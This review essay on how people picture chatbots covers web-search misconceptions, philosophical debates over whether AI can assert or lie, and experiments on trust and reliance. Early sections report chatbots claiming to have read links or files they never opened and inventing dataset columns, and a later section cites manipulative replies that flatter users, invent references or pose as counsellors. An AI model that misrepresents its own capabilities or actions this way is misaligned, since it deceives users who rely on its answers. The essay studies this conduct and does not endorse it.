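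The researchers started with 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code. They had language models pick out conversations in which a user seemed to expect something the chatbot couldn't do, and then read those conversations themselves. After they removed duplicates and text in other languages, 754 conversations were left, and 450 of them contained at least one such request. The most common type, found in 221 conversations, assumed the chatbot could access the web. One user listed pages of documentation and told the chatbot to "read these links carefully and learn from them".

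These 221 conversations make up about 2% of those screened, but that figure doesn't measure how many users believed the chatbot could search. The language models may have missed some cases, and most conversations gave users no reason to paste a link. Some people may have pasted one just to see what would happen. The conversations are more useful as a record of what happened after a user assumed the chatbot could search.

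The chatbot explicitly said it lacked some ability in only 25.3% of the 221 conversations. The researchers counted phrases such as "I cannot", so they will have missed milder corrections. In other conversations, the chatbot wrote as if it had opened the link. In one, it claimed to base its reply on "reviewing" a file on the code-sharing website GitHub. In another, it listed key points from a page of documentation but described a different method from the one on the page. Some users noticed, including one who replied "what are you talking about?" when the chatbot summarised a linked article as being about another topic.

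Correct details could be just as misleading. A user who asked for a program to analyse data on the Titanic's passengers received code with the right column names, probably because this popular practice dataset appears often in training data. When another user linked to a less familiar weather dataset, the chatbot made up columns for the month, day and hour, and the program failed. The user pasted in the error message, and the chatbot suggested checking that the dataset contained those columns but didn't acknowledge that it had guessed their names. The Titanic code produced no such error, so the user had no reason to suspect that the chatbot had never opened the file.

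People assumed the chatbot had web access from 144 internet addresses, and from 26 of those (18%) they made the same mistake in more than one conversation. People requested images or other non-text outputs from 62 addresses, but nobody repeated the request. The chatbot explicitly refused in 62.9% of those conversations, and users can see when no picture appears. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people learn from failures they can see. They also suggest that people may leave for good after an obvious failure, while a convincing summary of a page the chatbot never read gives them a reason to come back. The repeat counts are also imprecise because an internet address doesn't always correspond to one person.

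Many assistants can now open a link, so some of these requests would succeed. The difficulty remains when search is switched off, or when an employer offers a chatbot that can read company files but not the web. A chatbot with web access and one without it can look almost identical on screen.

### Which cues track retrieval?

In *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025), Brachman, Kunde and colleagues had 24 employees of a large technology company look for information with a chatbot that could choose which tools to use. According to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a blog post about the study, 17 of the employees talked about search, while only nine mentioned anything like a large language model. Many judged an answer's quality by simple features such as its length instead of the credibility of its sources, and they were often highly confident in wrong answers. O'Brien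 and colleagues add that these employees expected answers to come from what the chatbot had retrieved, not from its training data.

A cue helps users detect a search if it appears more often in answers that followed a search than in answers that did not. Even a good cue can be weak evidence when searches are rare. Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers followed a search, about the share in the ChatGPT conversations that volunteers donated to Amani and colleagues. Suppose also that links appear in 54 of those 60 answers and in 47 of the other 940. Of the 101 answers with links, 54 followed a search, so a user who sees links should be about 53% confident that the system searched. If every answer has a friendly tone, noticing that tone should leave the user's confidence at 6%.

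The table compares the cues from these studies by that standard.

| Cue | How people used it | Does it track retrieval? |
|---|---|---|
| A message such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" | Copilot's users described a search followed by a summary | Yes, for the reply as a whole, if the software displays the message when it runs a search |
| The search query | Two participants combined it with the links and inferred a search | Yes, if it is the query the system ran |
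| Links | Many took them as support for the answer, but few took them as a sign of a search | Partly, since a system can add links later or invent them |
| A sentence claiming to have read a page | Some programmers challenged it and others let it pass | Very little, since a chatbot without web access produced such sentences |
| Correct information about today | Interviewers used the weather to demonstrate live access | Yes, unless the user or the system had already supplied it |
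| Fit with what the user already believes | People distrusted surprising answers and accepted plausible ones | No |
| Conversational style or length | People compared the chatbot to a colleague, or judged answers by their length | No |
| Likeness to a familiar product | People reasoned from search engines or phone word suggestions | Only if the product works that way and did so this time |

Users can easily confuse a search message with a sentence about searching. The software displays a search message when it sends a query, whereas a sentence in the reply is generated text, and the model can write "after reviewing the page" without any page in its input. Even a real search can begin with a generated line announcing it, as in Anthropic's example about Claude Shannon. Users would need to look for the query or the progress message and give little weight to the chatbot's description of what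 it did.

Even a real search message applies only to the reply as a whole. A model can search for restaurants near Soho, find their addresses and then add an opening time from its weights. Amani and colleagues found claims in such replies that matched nothing the model had retrieved. A missing message doesn't prove that no search took place, since Degachi and colleagues' plain version searched the web every time without showing it.

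Live information is a useful cue because a model can't have learned today's weather in training. A model could still make up a forecast, so the cue works only if the user can check that the information is right. Someone in London can check the weather there by looking out of the window, but they may have to run the search themselves to check a news event.

Fit with prior belief is harder to dismiss as a cue, since it can be evidence about whether an answer is true. After hearing a claim they have good reason to doubt, people should be less confident in it than in one they already found likely. But Degachi and colleagues found that participants grew suspicious of surprising answers even when the answers were correct and the participants knew little about the topic. People who judge answers this way will tend to reject the ones that could have corrected a mistake. They also learn almost nothing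 from surprise about whether the system looked anything up, because an answer can contradict their beliefs whether it came from a web page or the model's weights.

A few participants used a cue that is much more useful for judging an answer's reliability than for telling whether it was looked up. P5 thought a chatbot performed better on tasks that many people had done before, because it would have more data about them. This is a sensible rule for unaided generation, which is less reliable on obscure subjects. Someone who can't tell whether a chatbot searched can still consider how much has been written about the subject. The rule is less useful when a popular mistake appears on thousands of pages.

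Companies could display more about where an answer came from, but not everyone would look. In Brachman and colleagues' study, 16 of the 24 employees wanted more detail about the system's reasoning, but only 11 of those 16 opened the details it provided. According to the blog post, the researchers also want systems to distinguish the sources they checked from the sources they used in the answer.

### What people want when a source disagrees

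A page that a chatbot finds by searching may contradict what the model would have answered from its weights. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 299 American chatbot users what should happen in that case. Participants read a short explanation of retrieval-augmented generation and these conflicts, and had to answer two questions about it correctly to continue. They then rated three principles on a nine-point scale and said how they would react to a chatbot that broke each one. The table shows the share who answered above the midpoint.

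| Principle | Agreed | Would trust the chatbot less if it broke this | Would use it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answer more for a more reliable source | 95.8% | 82.6% | 84.0% |
| Change the answer more when the source brings it closer to the truth | 93.0% | 87.6% | 86.0% |
| Keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it | 84.3% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

The figures for the first row come from the 144 people in the second round of the survey, because the researchers corrected the wording of that example after the first round.

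High agreement was almost inevitable for two of the principles, because the examples revealed the right answer. One described a chatbot that correctly answers that New York has 62 counties, and a source that wrongly lists 72. Few people would want the chatbot to switch to 72. When a chatbot finds both numbers in actual use, however, neither is marked as correct, and the user who asked doesn't know which one is. The principle about reliable sources is more practical, because people can judge a website's record without knowing the answer. The survey did not cover the hardest case, in which a generally reliable source contradicts an answer that may or may not be right.

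The results also describe participants' preferences rather than their own ideas about how chatbots work. Participants had just learned that a chatbot can hold one answer from training and find another on the web. Many of Degachi and colleagues' participants could not have described that situation clearly, even though they had used chatbots for at least a year.

Ashkinaze and colleagues then tested whether 13 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, followed the principles. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news site had given a particular number, and measured how far its answer moved. The models did little better than chance at moving further for more reliable sites, or for numbers that would bring them closer to the truth. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger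 models were generally better at moving towards the truth, but not at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones. The researchers supplied each claim, so the test doesn't measure how well an assistant chooses pages. Simple instructions, such as asking a model to rate a source's reliability before reconsidering its answer, improved some of the results.

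## Do people take a chatbot's answer as someone's word?

People learn most dates of birth, including their own, from someone telling them. A user who reads a chatbot's sentence about Claude Shannon's birthday may likewise take it as something a speaker has told them, or may take it as an instrument reading, like a thermometer's. The user could form the same belief either way, but would have different reasons for holding it and a different complaint if the date were wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can tell anybody anything. Other researchers have studied what ordinary people think, but their studies often fail to separate how people talk about a machine, what they believe about it and whether they hold it accountable.

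### Believing a speaker and reading an instrument

When people believe an outdoor thermometer that shows 14 degrees, they rely on its readings regularly matching the temperature. If the reading is wrong, they may buy a new thermometer, but they haven't been wronged. When a friend says it is 14 degrees outside, the listener could treat the friend as another instrument that is usually right, but most people would simply believe the friend. If the friend had never checked, the listener could fairly object, "But you told me it was 14", and expect an explanation.

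In the philosopher Richard Moran's account of testimony, a person who tells someone something gives an assurance that it is true and takes responsibility for its truth. The assurance is a reason to believe because the speaker freely offers it as one. A footprint, by contrast, is evidence whether or not anyone meant to leave it. On this account, a listener who treats a friend's remark only as a sign of what the friend probably thinks has not taken the friend's word.

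Critics object that an assurance doesn't make a statement true, since a careless friend can sincerely vouch for the wrong temperature. A defender can answer that the listener must also think the friend is in a position to know. People who will be held responsible for their mistakes also have a motive to avoid them, so accountability can be a sign of reliability. Whether it is a useful sign for a chatbot depends on whether anything like that motive influences its answers.

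Philosophers also disagree about how much a listener needs to know about a speaker. C. A. J. Coady treats testimony as a basic source of knowledge, like perception and memory, so people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. Nobody could justify this trust from their own observations alone, because their checks also depend on other people's word. Someone who looks up Shannon's birthday in an encyclopedia, for example, is still relying on what someone else said. Elizabeth Fricker thinks this standard is too lenient and that listeners need grounds for thinking that the particular speaker is sincere and competent on the subject. She thinks they can usually get these grounds by staying alert to signs of dishonesty or ignorance.

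Neither view applies easily to chatbots. Coady's permission covers what people tell one another, so a user can extend it to a chatbot only after deciding that chatbots tell people things. Fricker's listener watches for hesitation or evasion, but a model can give an obscure engineer's birthday as fluently as a famous one's. The user then has to rely on the chatbot's track record, which is also how people justify relying on thermometers.

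### Can a chatbot give its word?

Some philosophers think that a chatbot's sentences don't mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only when the right kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, illustrate the role of intention with ants that happen to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The sentence is correct, but the ants haven't told anybody anything. Yet people do learn the names of capitals from chatbots, which is a problem for this view. Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, describes the same tension: chatbots converse well, and standard theories explain conversation through the participants' beliefs and intentions, but nothing in the design of chatbots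 suggests that they have any.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, tries to resolve the tension by treating conversations with chatbots as a useful pretence. Children playing "the floor is lava" use a real carpet as a prop without believing that it is lava. Some pretences also teach people about the world. For example, saying that a town lies on the arch of the Italian boot invites listeners to imagine Italy as a boot so that they can find the town. Mallory thinks that users likewise imagine a character who wrote the chatbot's text, and then use the information outside the pretence. The simplest case is a pocket calculator. It doesn't understand the numerals it displays, but people "ask" it for a sum and learn the answer because its outputs reliably match arithmetic.

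Mallory's main argument is that the alternative would be delusion on an enormous scale. The standard example is ELIZA, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write it, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took such reactions as delusional thinking. Mallory replies that someone who truly believed in a new artificial being would probably have worried about switching it off at night. A theatregoer can cry over a character without believing the character exists, and the secretary may simply have wanted privacy.

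Some people may be neither deluded nor pretending. They may use a chatbot as they would a calculator, without imagining anyone inside it, or they may simply be mistaken, like the 6% of adults in the Searchlight poll who thought a human writes each reply. Mallory accepts that some users are mistaken, and bases the argument on what would best explain people's behaviour, not on asking them. Williams and Bayne raise a different objection: on Mallory's account, the only difference between a chatbot and a calculator is that the chatbot is a more convincing prop, but chatbots can also defend a claim, give reasons for it and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong.

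Freiman and Miller take a middle position, describing what machines provide as quasi-testimony. They also speak of "quasi-trust", which, as Williams and Bayne report it, combines a prediction that the machine will work with an expectation about what it ought to do. For example, a driver whose navigation system announces a turn into a river may feel let down as well as surprised. An obvious objection is that people also think a lift ought to stop at their floor, and that the obligation belongs to whoever built or maintains it. Freiman and Miller can accept much of this, since "quasi" already marks the difference from a human speaker, but they then have to explain who owes the user a correct answer.

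In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a speaker can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement, because its outputs need only be probable. Training that rewards correct answers may give its outputs that function, but according to Butlin and Viebahn, people still can't sanction the model.

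According to Williams and Bayne, people can sanction a speaker only if they can keep track of its credibility, the speaker is sensitive to how they judge it, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users can remember a chatbot's mistakes, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to how people judge it. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so losing credibility can't harm a chatbot. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report errors, though pressing the button doesn't punish it.

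Butlin and Viebahn require only that a speaker be capable of being sanctioned, so a stranger who gives a tourist directions meets the requirement despite having no reputation to lose with that tourist. Williams and Bayne argue that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about the day has some of the abilities of a person who asserts things, but understands little about beliefs or reputations, and adults seldom rely on a toddler's word for anything important. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots also qualify, with a different mix of abilities. Their proposal explains why both sides of the dispute sound partly right, but it gives users no way to judge how much responsibility goes with a proto-assertion.

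Hicks, Humphries and Slater are harsher, calling a chatbot's text "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter can ignore it. On this view, a chatbot's answer about someone's birthday is neither a lie nor honest, whether the date is invented or correct.

The best reply is that truth may affect what a model produces. Training can reward correct answers, and Williams and Bayne cite experiments on two of Meta's LLaMA models in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered those patterns, the models treated false statements as true, or true ones as false. This makes it hard to maintain that truth plays no part in the process, though Williams and Bayne conclude only that the models have states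 somewhat like beliefs. Even if a chatbot were indifferent to truth, that would not settle how reliable it is, since a calculator has no concern for truth and is almost always right.

If the chatbot can't give its word, the company behind it might be giving its own. Williams and Bayne discuss an example from Nickel in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The daughter speaks, but the request is her father's. Similarly, a police department that uses a program to issue traffic fines vouches for whatever the program writes. A general-purpose chatbot is different because nobody at the company has seen the sentence about Shannon, and a company that warns users about mistakes is hardly vouching for every sentence. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr, 2025) also rejects the idea that the chatbot merely speaks for its owner. Löhr argues that speakers have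 obligations to each other as particular people in a particular conversation, so transferring those obligations to an absent company changes what kind of obligations they are. That leaves a choice between saying that chatbots don't speak and expanding the idea of responsibility to fit them.

### Do people say that a machine can lie or know?

Someone who says "ChatGPT knows when Shannon was born" may only be talking loosely, as people do when they say a car doesn't want to start. They may instead believe that the system has knowledge. They may also hold it responsible, and think it has done something wrong if the date is false. People can do any of these without the others. Parents, for instance, may believe a two-year-old knows where the keys are without holding the child responsible for a wrong answer.

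Peters (2026) argues in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that someone who says a chatbot is conscious may be expressing pretence, an ordinary belief or a delusion, and researchers can't tell which from the words alone. This makes it harder to interpret results such as those of a University of Waterloo survey, in which two-thirds of respondents ascribed some degree of consciousness to tools like ChatGPT. What people ascribe also depends on how the system is introduced to them, according to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025).

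The clearest experiment on lying, Kneer's *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), gave 333 American adults a short story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want anyone to disturb her, so he says she is not in the hotel. In one version she is in her office, and in another she has just gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement happens to be true.

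When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was human or a robot, and they blamed the robot about as much as the human. When the statement happened to be true, 75% said that the human had lied and 64% said that the robot had. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only about 70 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real gap of that size. In this version, participants were clearly more likely to say that the human had intended to deceive the guest, and Kneer's regression implies shares of about 97% for the human and 78% for the robot.

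Most participants therefore readily applied the word "lie" to a machine. The experiment is much weaker evidence of whether they would credit a machine with beliefs, because the story said that the robot, Ken, "knows" the manager's habits and "thinks" she is in her office. Anyone who accepted the story had already accepted that a robot could say the opposite of what it thinks. A user who gets a wrong birthday from a chatbot isn't told what the system "thought".

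A typical chatbot error also lacks most of what makes people call something a lie. Kneer describes an older experiment by Coleman and Kay, who varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The speaker's belief had the most influence on whether people called the statement a lie, and actual falsity had the least. The word "lie" therefore fits a wrong date for Shannon poorly, unless the user thinks the chatbot had the right date and concealed it. Kneer's participants could agree that a robot that means to deceive is lying and still see ChatGPT's wrong answers as mistakes.

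Kneer reports a study with Stuart that tried to find out whether people mean it literally when they say an artificial agent knows something. Participants willing to say so could choose "knowledge" in scare quotes instead, but most did not. This is some evidence that they meant the word literally, though they may just have found scare quotes fussy. The stories in that study were about moral wrongdoing, and people's answers depend on the context. In another experiment Kneer describes, participants accepted that an AI's painting was art but would not say that the AI had wanted to make a painting, or even believed it was making one. Kneer also cites work by Banks in which people treated robots much like humans in tests of reasoning about other minds, but were reluctant to say outright that the robots had minds.

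Deception about what a machine can do may bother people more than a false statement. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study in which 498 people each read about a robot that lied, one that hid a capacity it had, or one that seemed to have a capacity it lacked. Participants found hiding a capacity the most deceptive and approved of it least. The chatbot in O'Brien and colleagues' study, which wrote as if it had opened links it could not open, most resembles the robot that seemed to have a capacity it lacked.

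Kneer's result needs repeating with language models. Kneer now leads a research project on conversations with AI. The project's page, HERA's *NIHAI*, lists experiments comparing the norms of assertion for chatbots and humans as still in preparation. One of the project's finished experiments gives a reason not to assume that people judge machines and humans alike. In difficult trade-offs, participants were more likely to want an AI than a human to choose the fair option, even if it somewhat reduced the overall benefit.

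### What users say about ChatGPT's false answers

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States about chatbot answers they had actually received, and interviewed 12 of them in early 2024. They use "banal deception" for cases in which a technology, such as a chatbot, misleads people without any intention to do so, because of how people interpret it.

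The survey can't show how many users feel deceived by ChatGPT, because the researchers included only people who said they had received deceptive responses. The list of deceptions was also very broad. Oversimplified answers were the most common choice, at 54%, followed by outdated information at 47% and factual errors at 40%. Only 16% reported fabricated stories. Few people would accuse a colleague of deceiving them because an explanation was too simple, so choosing "oversimplified" in a survey about deception doesn't mean that someone thinks ChatGPT broke its word.

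In the interviews, nine of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT lacks consciousness or doesn't deceive people intentionally, and should not be held responsible. P7 said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence," and also spoke of a lack of knowledge. People don't usually criticize an instrument, such as a thermometer, in these terms. This suggests that P7 thinks of ChatGPT as a poor worker or an ignorant informant, even while denying that it lied.

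People could talk to ChatGPT in one way and think about it in another. P3, P5 and P8 sometimes answered a bad response with little more than "you are wrong", yet P3 and P5 were among the nine interviewees who denied that ChatGPT deceives intentionally. P5 and P11, also among the nine, described it as trying to produce something that sounds right, which implies that it has a goal. A researcher who had only the interviewees' messages to ChatGPT might have concluded that they held it responsible for its answers.

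P10 showed the opposite pattern. P10 was the only interviewee to place the responsibility solely on ChatGPT, because the conversation was directly with ChatGPT and involved nobody else, but was also the only one who did not try to correct it after a wrong answer. P10 said, "that's wrong. That's kind of the end of it," whereas someone misled by a friend would normally have more to say.

### Ascribing motives to a statistical system

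Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, found a similar mixture when they studied manipulative replies. They call these "dark patterns", designers' term for interfaces that trick people into things like signing up for a service they don't want. The 34 participants, most of them young, each read 11 short scenarios. Every scenario had two replies to the same request, one neutral and one manipulative, which might flatter the user, promote a product or invent references. Participants said whether either reply seemed manipulative, which they preferred and who was responsible.

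Some participants thought the system was trying to persuade them. Others insisted that it was only predicting text. A third group accepted that the system has no inner life but still described its replies in terms of care, desire or disappointment. Shi and colleagues don't report how many people were in each group. Those in the third group may have been speaking loosely, engaging in Mallory's pretence, or holding two beliefs that they had never compared. The interviews didn't include a test to distinguish these possibilities, such as offering people a more literal wording and seeing whether they preferred it.

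Participants who knew that the system is statistical still expected things of it. P25 complained about a flattering reply, saying that the system "should tell you" if you ask a bad question. This resembles the expectation that Freiman and Miller describe, since P25 was objecting that the chatbot had failed to do what it should, not merely reporting surprise. But participants were asked during the session to look for manipulation, and the interviewer explained the category to those who saw none. People may expect less of a chatbot when nobody has prompted them to judge it.

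Treating a chatbot as an instrument does not necessarily make someone more cautious. P26, who reported knowing little about AI, read a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact" with "no room for deception or manipulation". People who believe that someone is speaking may wonder what the speaker wants, but P26 saw no speaker and so had no motive to suspect. In the same study, P24 expected to believe immediately that "the AI is right" after it praised the user's intelligence.

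Human-like wording and voices might encourage people to take a chatbot's answer as someone's word. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of earlier research, including a 2024 study by Cohn and colleagues, human-like voices, empathetic phrasing and a system's use of "I" can make information seem more accurate and less risky, even when its quality is the same. But a rating of accuracy doesn't show that listeners thought someone had vouched for the information. A pleasant voice could also make the product seem better built, as a solid case can make a thermometer seem more accurate. If listeners take "I" as an assurance, they should feel more wronged by an error than listeners who heard "the system". If they are only impressed by the product, the wording shouldn't affect how wronged they feel. Ratings collected before anyone discovers an error can't show which explanation is correct.

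### Who answers for a wrong answer?

Most users hold someone other than the chatbot responsible for its answers, though a sizeable minority blame the chatbot itself. In Zhan and colleagues' survey, 50% held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible for misleading answers, 21% held ChatGPT itself responsible and 10% its users. In the interviews, where people could name several parties, eight of the 12 participants named the developers, five named the company that runs the service and four named the users.

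Shi and colleagues' participants assigned responsibility differently depending on the kind of manipulation. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 of the 34 held the company responsible and eight the model. When a chatbot supplied academic references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. People may see a false professional identity as a company's decision and false references as a fault in the model, but the numbers are small and each kind of manipulation appeared in only one scenario.

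People can blame the model without treating it as a speaker who broke its word, just as they can blame the brakes for a car accident and mean only that the brakes caused it. One of Shi and colleagues' participants explained that "the model itself might have bias", and another that it was the model's nature to respond to input. Both remarks sound more like explanations than accusations. The survey answer "ChatGPT itself" is ambiguous in the same way, so the 21% who chose it may include people who were naming a cause. A researcher could distinguish the two meanings by asking whether ChatGPT owes the user an apology, or whether it would be fair to be angry with it.

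The ambiguity affects the people who make and use these systems. Kneer cites experiments, run with Stuart, in which participants judged the humans behind a robot less harshly when they could blame the robot. Warnings can also make responsibility less clear. One participant in the dark-patterns study thought the model and the company shared the blame, but that a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area".

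Users can also respond by withdrawing their trust. After a deceptive answer, 54% of respondents to Zhan and colleagues' survey kept using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Eight of the interviewees used it less for the task that had gone wrong. Butlin and Viebahn describe this kind of credibility tracking, but people also stop using a faulty thermometer, so reduced use can't show whether they had taken ChatGPT's word.

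People can also seek an apology from a human speaker. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz explain in *Chatbot apologies* that apologies express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust. They argue that a chatbot's "I'm sorry" has only the form of an apology, because it echoes what people say and there are reasons to doubt that a chatbot is the kind of agent that can apologise. If a friend apologises for guessing the temperature, that is some reason to expect more care next time. But five of Zhan and colleagues' interviewees saw no improvement after they corrected ChatGPT, and the four who did had all given it explicit instructions. Such instructions don't change the model's weights, so a user who asks for the same birthday in a new conversation may get the same wrong date.

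## Does a user's picture of the machine change how much they rely on it?

Mishra worried that people who picture a chatbot looking up its answers in a database, the most common choice in the Searchlight poll, would trust chatbots too much. This assumes that the picture affects how people use the answers. But people who already like chatbots might both imagine a database and accept whatever the chatbot says, in which case correcting the picture would not change how much they rely on it. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people different descriptions of the same system and comparing how they use its answers. The few studies that have done this mostly varied whether people saw the chatbot as a machine or a companion, not whether they thought it looked things up.

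There is also reason to expect the effect to be modest, because an answer's origin matters only as a clue to its reliability. A user's picture of the machine should therefore make little difference to people who already know how often a chatbot is right about the kind of question they are asking, and more to people who don't.

### People who think ChatGPT is intelligent take its advice more often

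*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a study of 410 American adults, conducted in the summer of 2024. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could switch to it. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers (62.7%).

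Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states from 1 to 100, either before or after these questions. The ratings fell into two groups. "Intelligence", which included knowing, memory, planning and reasoning, averaged 59, while "experience", which included happiness, fear and guilt, averaged 12.

The advice contradicted a participant's first answer on about 39% of the questions, and participants switched on 58% of those. They switched more often if they rated ChatGPT higher for intelligence (regression coefficient 0.31, 95% interval 0.15 to 0.46) and less often if they rated it higher for experience (−1.04, 95% interval −2.04 to −0.04).

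Each coefficient is the change in the percentage of switches associated with one more point on the rating scale. Among people who thought ChatGPT had almost no feelings, 10 more points for intelligence went with about 3 percentage points more switching. The coefficient for experience, −1.04, looks larger, but its interval almost reaches zero. The model also let the effect of each rating depend on the other, so if the researchers entered the raw ratings, −1.04 describes people who gave ChatGPT almost no intelligence, and few participants did. Colombatto and colleagues call the link with experience weak.

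Participants separately rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was, and 57% allowed at least some possibility that it is conscious. These ratings had a slightly negative correlation with switching (−0.10), and a Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against a positive one. Yet people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). Their stated trust would have suggested that they relied on it more, but in this task they did not.

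These are all correlations, so they don't show that thinking ChatGPT is intelligent makes people follow its advice. Good experiences with ChatGPT might lead someone both to rate its intelligence highly and to follow its advice. The task probably didn't produce the ratings, since people who rated ChatGPT's intelligence before the questions gave it about the same score as people who rated it afterwards (58 and 60). But the study couldn't separate a belief about intelligence from general goodwill towards the product.

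The ratings are also little evidence of where people thought the answers came from. Someone who pictures ChatGPT as a vast database might rate it highly on memory and knowing, but so might someone who pictures it as a well-read speaker.

Following the advice more often didn't make participants more accurate on average, and their final accuracy was 63.1%. When they disagreed with "ChatGPT" on a question with two options, each was right half the time, because both were equally accurate. Participants got no feedback on which answers were correct, so they couldn't discover that "ChatGPT" was no more accurate than they were.

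### Changing the picture with a five-minute video

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues tested cause and effect by changing people's picture of language models. They randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch a video presenting the models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video.

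Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had a similar introduction, conclusion and explanation of how models learn from data. The machine video explained next-word prediction using a sentence about a favourite summer activity, which the model might continue with "beach", "waterpark" or "mountains". The tool video listed uses for language models and gave tips on writing requests. The companion video compared talking to a language model with talking to a close friend who cares about you.

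Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how fully language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Only the companion video changed these ratings.

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions or beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

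The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers were doing more than repeating what they had heard.

The machine video had no such effect. People who had just watched its explanation of next-word prediction credited language models with about as much mental capacity as people who had watched no video. But they felt more positive about language models (4.98 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70).

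In August 2025, nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants, who used chatbots no more than once or twice a week. This time they also measured reliance, by having each person answer eight difficult questions with two options, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with a reply that the researchers had produced in advance with GPT-4o and presented as coming from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of the replies gave the wrong answer. Half of the right replies and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. According to one reply, for example, people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, Jamaica has completely banned diving there, and tour companies run dives to the site.

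Participants chose the same answer as Theta about equally often in all four groups: 75.8% of the time with no video, 75.1% with the machine video, 74.4% with the tool video and 76.6% with the companion video. These differences could easily be due to chance. The companion video again led people to ascribe greater mental capacities to language models, but it did not noticeably change how much they relied on Theta.

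This result rules out a large effect, but it is weaker evidence against a small one. As in Colombatto and colleagues' study, participants who credited language models with more cognitive capacity relied on them more. Each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of agreeing with Theta by about 1.18. If this link were entirely causal, the companion video, which raised cognitive ratings by about half a point in the first study, would lift agreement from 75.5% to roughly 77%. Each group's estimate was uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so the experiment could not have detected such a small rise.

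A few minutes of using Theta also counteracted some of the messages. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated language models' cognitive capacities before answering the questions gave them 5.83, while those who rated them afterward gave them 5.41. The tool group showed a similar drop, from 5.33 to 4.79. Seeing a system contradict itself may affect people's picture of it about as much as a video does.

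The machine video did make a difference when Theta contradicted itself. Participants overall agreed with 85% of the consistent replies and 62% of the contradictory ones, compared with 87% and 57% in the machine group. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant.

But people who rejected more contradictory replies did not necessarily reject more errors, because half of those replies reached the right answer. Half of the consistent replies were wrong, and the machine group accepted consistent replies as readily as the other groups did. Across all the groups, participants were right only about 45% of the time, whether or not Theta contradicted itself, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues suspect that Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed, since participants agreed with about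 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones.

The machine video was also not designed to test the database picture. Its script explained that a model predicts one word at a time, but not that it may do so without opening any document or that a fluent answer can be false. The researchers asked participants about mental capacities, not about where answers come from. Some viewers may have concluded that the model looks up a fact and then predicts the words to express it. P10 in Degachi and colleagues' study combined a database with next-word prediction in much the same way.

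### Telling people about an AI's motives or values

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that gave participants the same conversational AI but different beliefs about its motives. Changing those beliefs could make the AI seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. These are all impressions of the system, and Colombatto and colleagues found that impressions and behaviour can point in opposite directions, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether people would accept more of the AI's answers.

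In the ASU News interview *Friend or foe?*, Pataranutaporn called AI a "mirror" of the user. Good experiences improve a person's mental model of AI, which affects whether they keep using it. If that is right, the correlation between ascribing intelligence to an AI and taking its advice could reflect influence in both directions.

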